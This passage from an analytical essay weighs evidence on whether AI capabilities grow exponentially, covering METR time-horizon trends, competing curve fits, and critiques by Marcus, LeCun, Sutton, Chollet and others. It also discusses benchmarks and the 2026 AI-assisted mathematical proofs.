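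The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves because a constant proportional error doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time is twice too long, horizons of one, two and four hours should be 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, but they still double at the same pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, although plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grew with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

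### The same record in two units

Under METR's formula, Nesov's straight line and METR's exponential can both be right. The model with α = 6 had a horizon of 64 minutes. If α, the measure of ability, rises by 1 every year, the horizon goes to 128 minutes, then 256, then 512, so ability grows linearly while the horizon grows exponentially. Nesov notes that most measures of AI look linear and that time horizons are the exception.

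Both descriptions assume that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the models' results. The curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

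GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, at the start of the flat stretch, so some of the growth that followed took less improvement than METR's chart implies. The same argument makes the later growth more impressive, since models have been well past 30 minutes since 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons measured in hours have grown exponentially.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

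Many technologies improve exponentially at first and then level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit this pattern at least as well. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the logistic curve

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)).

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The curve is almost exponential at the start, steepest halfway to its ceiling and flat at the end. The best fit put the halfway point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

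METR had also considered a logistic curve, but rejected it because growth in the horizon showed no sign of slowing. The two groups used much the same measurements but calculated a curve's error differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. The table shows how each method treats a curve that gives twice the correct horizon for an early model and for a recent one.

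| Model | Horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 34 min | 18,769 | 1 |

When the error is measured in minutes, missing the early models by a large factor adds almost nothing to the total error, so the last few models determine the curve's shape. Those models came out within about a year, and over such a short period most smooth curves look nearly straight, including the middle of an S-curve. When the error is measured in doublings, all the models since 2019 count equally, and the steady exponential fits well.

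METR's choice suits these data better. Its error bars have typically been a factor of about two in each direction, so the uncertainty in minutes is largest for the newest models. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. Ge and colleagues' S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise misses in minutes.

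Ge and colleagues also explained why progress might plateau. They treated a model's horizon as the product of a base ability, which comes largely from pretraining, and a boost from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. For example, pretraining might raise the horizon from 1 minute to 10 and stall, and reasoning might then raise it to 100 minutes and stall too. An observer might take these two tenfold gains for steady exponential growth until the second one ended. In their fit, the turning point was November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off unless there was another breakthrough.

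One theorem shows that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one flattens, though at a falling rate. In Greenblatt's figures, the doubling time shortened between 2024 and 2025, which means the growth rate rose. But the theorem assumes that all the S-curves are equally steep, and a new technique that improves faster than the old one could produce this acceleration.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four growth curves for ability, including a straight line and one that levels off, fitted METR's results equally well, so past data alone could not settle the question. The first model with a horizon of 125 years was forecast to arrive between June 2031 and October 2033 if ability grew in a straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if its growth accelerated.

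### The forecasts after July 2026

Ge and colleagues' two-part model gave about the same time horizons as METR's exponential until around 3 July 2026, when their curve flattened and METR's kept rising. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so METR's measurement of it is a fair test of the two forecasts.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling of the single S-curve should be no more than about four and a half hours. The other forecasts in the table start from GPT-5's horizon and run for the 392 days until Astra's launch.

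| Forecast | Horizon on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its turning point in June 2025 | At most about 4.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | About 8 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | About 27 hours |
| METR's result for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The single S-curve was wrong by a factor of about nine. The two-part model did somewhat better. It implied a horizon of about 7 hours in early July. Reasoning was then only just past its turning point, so it could have added almost another doubling, taking the horizon to about 14 hours, plus any remaining growth in base ability. Even if METR's human times were 2.3 times too long, Astra's horizon would still be 17 hours.

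The original seven-month trend also failed, because progress was much faster. In April 2026, Understanding AI still expected that models would not manage week-long tasks until 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from February 2026, came closer. It put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not arrived by November.

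Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and their plateau depended on there being no new breakthrough. They could now point to OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began to fall much faster in early 2026, as a second wave of growth in base ability. This would preserve their account of why progress looks exponential but make it much harder to test, since they could count any further growth as evidence of another breakthrough. To predict a plateau, they would need a way to tell in advance that no breakthrough is coming.

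### Signs of acceleration, and slower progress at work

Even if progress is linear, its speed can change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, measured in points rather than time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a version of this index. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range about 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps with AI research.

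On a simple reading of Nesov's argument, progress should have slowed when growth in chip sales did. But Anthropic's own computing power may have grown faster than the industry's, and research by AI is a resource that chip sales do not capture. The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. One version, which fitted the data quite well, had a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Taken alone, that version suggests less acceleration.

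Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the exponential charts mislead people about ordinary work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on tasks inside the two companies. His measure is the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. Extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. By his calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

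Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks. If 15 per cent of requests inside a company are impossible, a model must succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and it may do that only on very short tasks. Naam discusses this objection, as well as the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead. Four months is also too short to establish a growth rate. But METR's own findings support his main point. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and it found that models do worse on messier ones. Horizons for vision-based computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, though METR found similar exponential trends across the fields it studied.

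### The first-step fallacy

These differences between fields raise an older objection, that AI may not advance towards general capability along a single line. Hubert Dreyfus made this objection to symbolic AI from the 1960s on. Researchers such as Herbert Simon had taken early programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems as first steps towards a thinking machine. Dreyfus called this inference the first-step fallacy, because an early success is a step towards a goal only if the same path leads there. He compared AI research to "tree climbing with one's eyes on the moon". On this view, measured progress, even if it is accelerating, doesn't show whether a method can reach the goal.

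Dreyfus had a specific reason to think that progress in symbolic AI would not lead to general intelligence. He held that skilled people mostly do not follow rules but judge situations using practical know-how that comes from having a body, goals and a culture. He did not believe that anyone could write this know-how down as symbols. Chess is a good example of the fallacy of mistaking early success for progress towards general intelligence, but an awkward one for Dreyfus, because in the 1960s he lost a match, arranged by Seymour Papert, to a chess program called Mac Hack. Chess programs kept improving until Deep Blue beat the world champion, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

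The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the objection to deep learning in 2021. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, summarised by Eevee (2021) under the same title, lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, including the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Mitchell argued that systems such as GPT-3 were not first steps towards general intelligence because they lacked common sense. She also warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that make a program's achievement sound like the human ability it resembles.

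In a reply to Eevee's summary, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But he thought it misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Deep Blue could not do this, so the comparison with chess programs is weaker for language models.

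Mitchell had also stressed that things people find easy, such as tidying a room, are often hard for machines. Ngo applied the point in reverse, answering that if chess and Go had turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. Bill Benzon objected in the same discussion that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. Later results in mathematics have favoured Ngo. Latent.Space reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians.

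FrontierMath problems have definite answers, however, and Mitchell's objection is stronger for work that does not. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November tests, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index. These failures show that models are better at some kinds of work than others. To show that AI is climbing a tree, a critic would need evidence that judgement stays flat while performance on checkable tasks rises, which requires repeating the same tests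 over several generations of models.

The term "time horizon" may be a wishful mnemonic, because someone who hears that a model has a one-week horizon may imagine a colleague who can work unsupervised for a week. METR compares its task lengths to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, and warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

### How expectations change the pace

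A forecast about AI can influence how AI develops, because investors act on it. Sociologists have studied such effects since the 1990s in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described how promises turn into requirements. Researchers promise a result to win support. Once funders and competitors accept the promise, the researchers have to pursue it, and the funders pay for the equipment and staff that make success more likely.

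Moore's law, the standard example, held for decades partly because so many companies worked to meet it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised this to every two years. Chipmakers planned their products around the expected pace because they assumed their rivals would keep to it. The industry published roadmaps so that suppliers could have the right machines ready in time.

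Nguyen and Fithian note that the New York Times has compared METR's chart to Moore's law. They presume that the chart has also persuaded many people that AI will bring high returns on investment, though they offer no direct evidence. But they also believe it helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and the American senator Bernie Sanders.

If ability grows with the logarithm of resources, progress depends heavily on investors' expectations, and a forecast of a plateau could help to cause one. In the earlier illustration, a gain of 4 points a year required 98 times as much computation after five years. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys 5.7 times as much by then, so spending still has to grow about 17-fold. Investors will pay for that only if they believe in the results. If they stop believing and hold spending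 constant, progress falls to 1.5 points a year, even though the method works as well as before.

Confidence also tends to be greatest at some distance from the evidence. In a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weaknesses, while managers and users who relied on it had fewer doubts. He called this the certainty trough. Confidence in METR's time horizons may follow the same pattern. METR's staff publish notes on how uncertain their estimates are, but readers who know only the chart see a smooth line.

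Mitchell describes the history of AI as a series of "springs", with optimistic predictions and heavy investment, and "winters", with disappointment and cuts. She blames the cycle partly on how little anyone understands intelligence. Money alone cannot prevent a winter, since Rosenblatt's publicity and the Navy's support did not produce a way to train a second layer. If progress slows again, the scaling curves could help show why. If companies bought less computation but loss still fell as expected for the amount they used, that would suggest a shortage of money. If loss stopped falling while computation kept growing, that would suggest a limit in the method.

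## Whether language models lead to general capability

Some of the best-known critics of language models expect the method to reach a limit, however much investors spend on it. They accept that neural networks can learn a great deal, but argue that a network trained mainly to predict text will always lack something that general capability requires. Marcus thinks it lacks symbols, LeCun a model of the physical world, and Sutton experience of its own. François Chollet, the French researcher who created the deep-learning software Keras, has long argued that such a network cannot handle problems its training has not prepared it for.

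### Marcus's essay of March 2022

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked GPT-3 to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote, "drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus argued that deep learning recognises patterns, so it works when a case resembles the training data and a roughly right answer is good enough, but fails on outliers. For example, a Tesla driving itself did not recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road because, he argued, its training data contained nothing similar. He thought more data would make such cases rarer but could not eliminate them, so he expected larger models to become more fluent without becoming trustworthy.

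Marcus went through the essay line by line and graded it himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

| Claim in 2022 | His verdict in March 2024 | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Models make stupid errors and invent facts | Still true | Still true, though on much harder tasks than the juice story |
| Predicting words well is not comprehension | Still true | Open, because nobody has an agreed test of comprehension |
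| Scaling laws may not hold forever | Still true | Open, with no clear break so far |
| Returns may already be diminishing | Scaling has helped but solved none of the problems | Too early: the best MMLU score rose from Chinchilla's 67.5% to GPT-4's 86.4% in a year |
| Scaling may not produce safe driverless cars | Pending, with "still no commercial rollout" | Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco |
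| Hybrids are the best way forward | Pending | Depends on what counts as a hybrid |

The essay also cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorise the map. But the deep-learning entries were game-playing networks, not language models, so the contest supports Marcus's case for symbolic methods better than his case against scaling up text prediction.

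Marcus called the essay "right on the money" in 2024 and wanted to change little except the examples and the title, which he would have softened slightly. In February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he listed five developments that he said vindicated him, including that OpenAI still had nothing that deserved the name GPT-5 and that reasoning models such as o1 had needed a new technique. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Marcus then declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that the field was coming round to his view, and in a May 2026 post he called the essay's substance "100% correct".

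Marcus reaches that verdict by judging the essay on its narrowest claim, that pretraining ever larger language models would not be enough for general intelligence. This claim has held up so far, since developers have added reinforcement learning and tools. But he also suggested that returns might already be diminishing, and most of the progress that made language models famous came afterwards. His most successful forecast was more specific. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Fortune, February 2025), he expected extra reasoning time to help in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate verified data, but much less with open-ended problems.

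### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that each token they produce joins the input for the next one. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability

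(1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 1,000 tokens, less than two pages of English, it is 0.004 per cent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the chance halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1 per cent and about every 700 when e is 0.1 per cent. Better training therefore only postpones the failure. In posts collected in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He concluded in slides at an NYU seminar that autoregressive LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

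The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Nouha Dziri and colleagues dropped the other assumption in *Faith and Fate* (2023) and allowed for recovery. If a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with a probability of at most c at each step, its chance s of being right after n steps satisfies

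s_n ≤ (1 − e − c) × s_(n−1) + c.

This limit falls towards c / (e + c), not towards zero. The table shows its value for e = 0.01.

| Chance of recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Whether errors accumulate therefore depends on how often a model recovers from them. Dziri and colleagues considered only lucky recoveries, in which a wrong input happens to give the right result, and these should be rare. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can also correct its own mistakes. When it writes out its reasoning, it can state a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

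Another participant tried to predict where models would fail to recover from their mistakes. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model learns to continue correctly after a slip. Scientific papers rarely show the mistakes their authors made along the way, so a model that only imitates them has few examples of recovery to learn from. The worry was reasonable for such a model. Reinforcement learning has since given models practice on their own mistakes, and OpenAI reported that o1 learned to recognise and correct them.

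Errors are also not independent, and this can make failure more likely, because an error that stays in the input may cause more errors later. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect, in which a 1 per cent chance of failure that grows by a hundredth of its current value at each step reaches 2.7 per cent by the hundredth step.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues are more optimistic in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). They argue that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text, the key tokens, depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. This alone does not make long answers more reliable. If all the errors in a hundred tokens occur in nine key tokens, and the average number of errors is still one, each key token fails 11 per cent of the time. The chance that all nine are right is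 then 35 per cent, no better than LeCun's 37. The decay slows only if key tokens become rarer in longer texts. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that they do, but they also describe the share of key tokens as stable, which would keep the decay exponential. They have better evidence for voting, which means taking the most common answer from several attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score by 17.9 points, because wrong attempts tended to disagree with each other while right ones agreed.

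LeCun's formula failed as a forecast about working systems. In METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra completes half of the tasks that take people about 40 hours, and each of those tasks requires far more than a thousand tokens. LeCun also told Fridman that language models reason primitively because they use the same amount of computation for every token. He expected that within a few years there would be systems that plan their answers, but with a design "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Six months later, OpenAI announced o1, which is autoregressive and uses more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens.

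### Models of the physical world

LeCun's case for training on something other than text starts from how much a child sees. In the interview he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text that trains a large language model. Much of this is repetitive, but he thinks the repetition allows a child to learn how objects behave. The number of bytes can't be decisive, though, since people born blind also develop general intelligence.

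LeCun also thinks the method behind language models does not work for video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. A network that had to predict each pixel of a tree in the wind would waste capacity on the leaves. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) take a damaged or incomplete image and predict an abstract summary of the whole image. The summary can record that the tree is swaying and leave out the individual leaves.

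In a debate that The Decoder summarised, Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued that simple goals can produce complex results. He gave the example of evolution, which selects only for reproduction but produced brains. He also cited language models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data.

LeCun has underestimated what a model can learn from text. In January 2022 he told Fridman that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and he doubted that any text explained this. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

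But describing what happens to an object is different from picking it up. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports that LeCun now stresses systems that can operate reliably in the real world. METR found much shorter time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision, which gives this version of the claim some support. But those horizons were also growing exponentially, which would not be expected under a fixed limit.

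### Sutton's objection to imitation

Advocates of scaling often quote Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but in September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen if it acts, so it never learns from unexpected results of its actions. He also argued that it has no goal, and that without one, no action is better or worse than another.

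He predicted that systems able to learn from their own experience would overtake language models, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo trained on human games. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, because they depend on knowledge that people wrote down.

Patel replied that imitation gives reinforcement learning a place to start. A network with random weights would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would rarely if ever earn a reward to learn from. A model trained on a lot of mathematics might succeed once in a hundred attempts, and training can build on that success.

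Developers have since trained their best models in roughly this order, and it works well where a program can check the result. In Sutton's favor, much of the later improvement came from models learning from their own attempts, the kind of learning he recommended. His stronger claim, that systems should learn from experience without human text, remains untested at scale. No system trained that way has come close to language models on a broad range of work.

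### Chollet's ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Someone who has practised a thousand chess openings may play better than a beginner without being quicker to learn a new game. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must supply the missing grid in another pair. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and turn it red. People usually see such rules quickly. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

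| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, released version | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% on the standard setup |
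| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |

In mid-2024 the low scores fitted Chollet's view that language models retrieve and apply memorised patterns. He has also said that OpenAI set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, because it led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research and because language models drew attention away from everything else (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

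The o3 result changed his mind about part of this. He called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He said it still lacked general intelligence, because it failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score below 30 per cent on his next test. The released version of o3 scored 3 per cent on that test. He also said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

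Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in late 2025. Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation concluded that models could now reason well in fields that their training data covered thoroughly. They suspected that ARC had become one of these fields, because Google's Gemini 3 had used the test's colour code in its reasoning without being given the code.

The ARC Prize Foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it, and is scored on how many actions this takes compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game. The foundation argued that AI would not have general intelligence as long as this gap in learning between people and AI remained.

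GPT-6.2 Astra closed the gap eight months later, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Its score was almost 30 points lower on the standard setup, so the result depended a good deal on the software around the model. Developers also knew what kind of test to prepare for. Even so, each version has lasted less time than the one before it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about 20 months. Chollet was right each time that a high score on one test did not mean general intelligence. But the results are weak evidence for a permanent barrier, and by his own criterion the important question is whether he can design a fourth version.

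### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

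Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. They also did no better when the researchers gave them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus asked in the title of an essay whether the paper was "a knockout blow".

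A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability, however. The table uses LeCun's formula with moves in place of tokens.

| Discs | Moves | All correct, at 99% per move | All correct, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Alex Lawsen published the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, partly as a joke and with Claude Opus as co-author. It contained errors, but two of its points were sound. Apple's river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers with a boat that holds three, and the researchers had counted the models' answers to it as failures. Models also wrote a correct program to print the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi when Lawsen asked for that instead of a list of all 32,767 moves.

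The rebuttals don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of a five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11. If length were the only problem, the river crossing should have been easier. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise found all over the internet, so familiarity probably helped, as one would expect from Marcus's argument about outliers.

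In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested whether a language model could complete a very long task without error. They gave a small model the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs and asked for one move at a time. For each move, they sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The experiment shows that a long chain of steps can succeed even when single answers are sometimes wrong. It is not evidence that the model could plan the task alone, because people had divided it up.

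### The proofs of 2026

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Marcus explained in Nautilus as "repeating a lot, understanding little". Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this description, because a model cannot repeat a proof that nobody has written. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. Four months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Hundreds of smaller results followed in October.

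On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line. This gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that somebody asked him at dinner the night before the announcement whether a proof would take several more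 years, and he advised them not to be sure.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Lean's community checked whether the formal statement matched the real hypothesis, whether the code compiled and proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their verdict, "We have full confidence". If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody could repair, the chance of a proof with no such error would have been about 1 in 36 million. Repeated checking and correction made a proof of this length possible.

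In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that current AI could have achieved it without Alpöge, who guided the work for months. He noted that the work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else.

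The objection about guidance applies to the Riemann proof but much less to the October results. Torres notes that OpenAI's model produced most of those from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because developers sell closely related language models for programming and office work. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. A mathematician can easily discard a thousand failed proofs because Lean identifies them, but no program can identify a bad business plan.

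De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. This is a serious complaint about the proofs' value to mathematicians, though Torres cites two number theorists who discuss what the new ideas could lead to. Even if the objection is right, the parrot comparison fails, because Claude contributed to an argument that no person had found in 167 years.

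### Learning on the job and paid work

Sutton's point about experience still describes a practical weakness of language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. It can keep notes and read them later, but its work does not change the network. In 2025, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. A student tries once, the teacher writes down the mistakes, and a new student who has never touched a saxophone reads the notes before trying. Better notes would help, but not enough for any student to learn to play.

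Notes can teach more about office work than about playing the saxophone, because much of what a new employee learns is information, such as who approves an invoice. Models that accept larger inputs can take in more of this information. A fair test would compare a model that has kept notes for six months at one company with a new copy that has only the company's manuals. If the model with notes did hardly better, the weakness would be serious.

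The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work that is harder to check than a proof. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. Common failures included corrupt files and unfinished work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of its earlier model Claude Opus 5.5.

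This is the strongest evidence against the idea that language models improve only where a program can mark the answers. It is weaker evidence about general capability, because the index leaves out physical work and each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so nobody has to spend months finding out what the client wants.

Reliability also matters more than one might expect from the average. A client who gives Fable 5.2 ten such projects can expect about four to come back at a professional standard, but has to inspect all ten because they don't know in advance which four. Inspecting a short animation takes a few minutes, but properly inspecting a set of building plans may cost nearly as much as hiring an architect.

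## What critics proposed instead and whether hybrid systems prove them right

From the start, symbolic AI offered systems that can show how they reached each answer, which a client who has to inspect everything a language model delivers might prefer. In more than fifty years, purely symbolic systems have done well in narrow fields but have never come close to general capability. The dispute has therefore moved to hybrid systems. Many of the best-known AI systems combine a neural network with a symbolic part, and both sides count them as successes.

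### Expert systems

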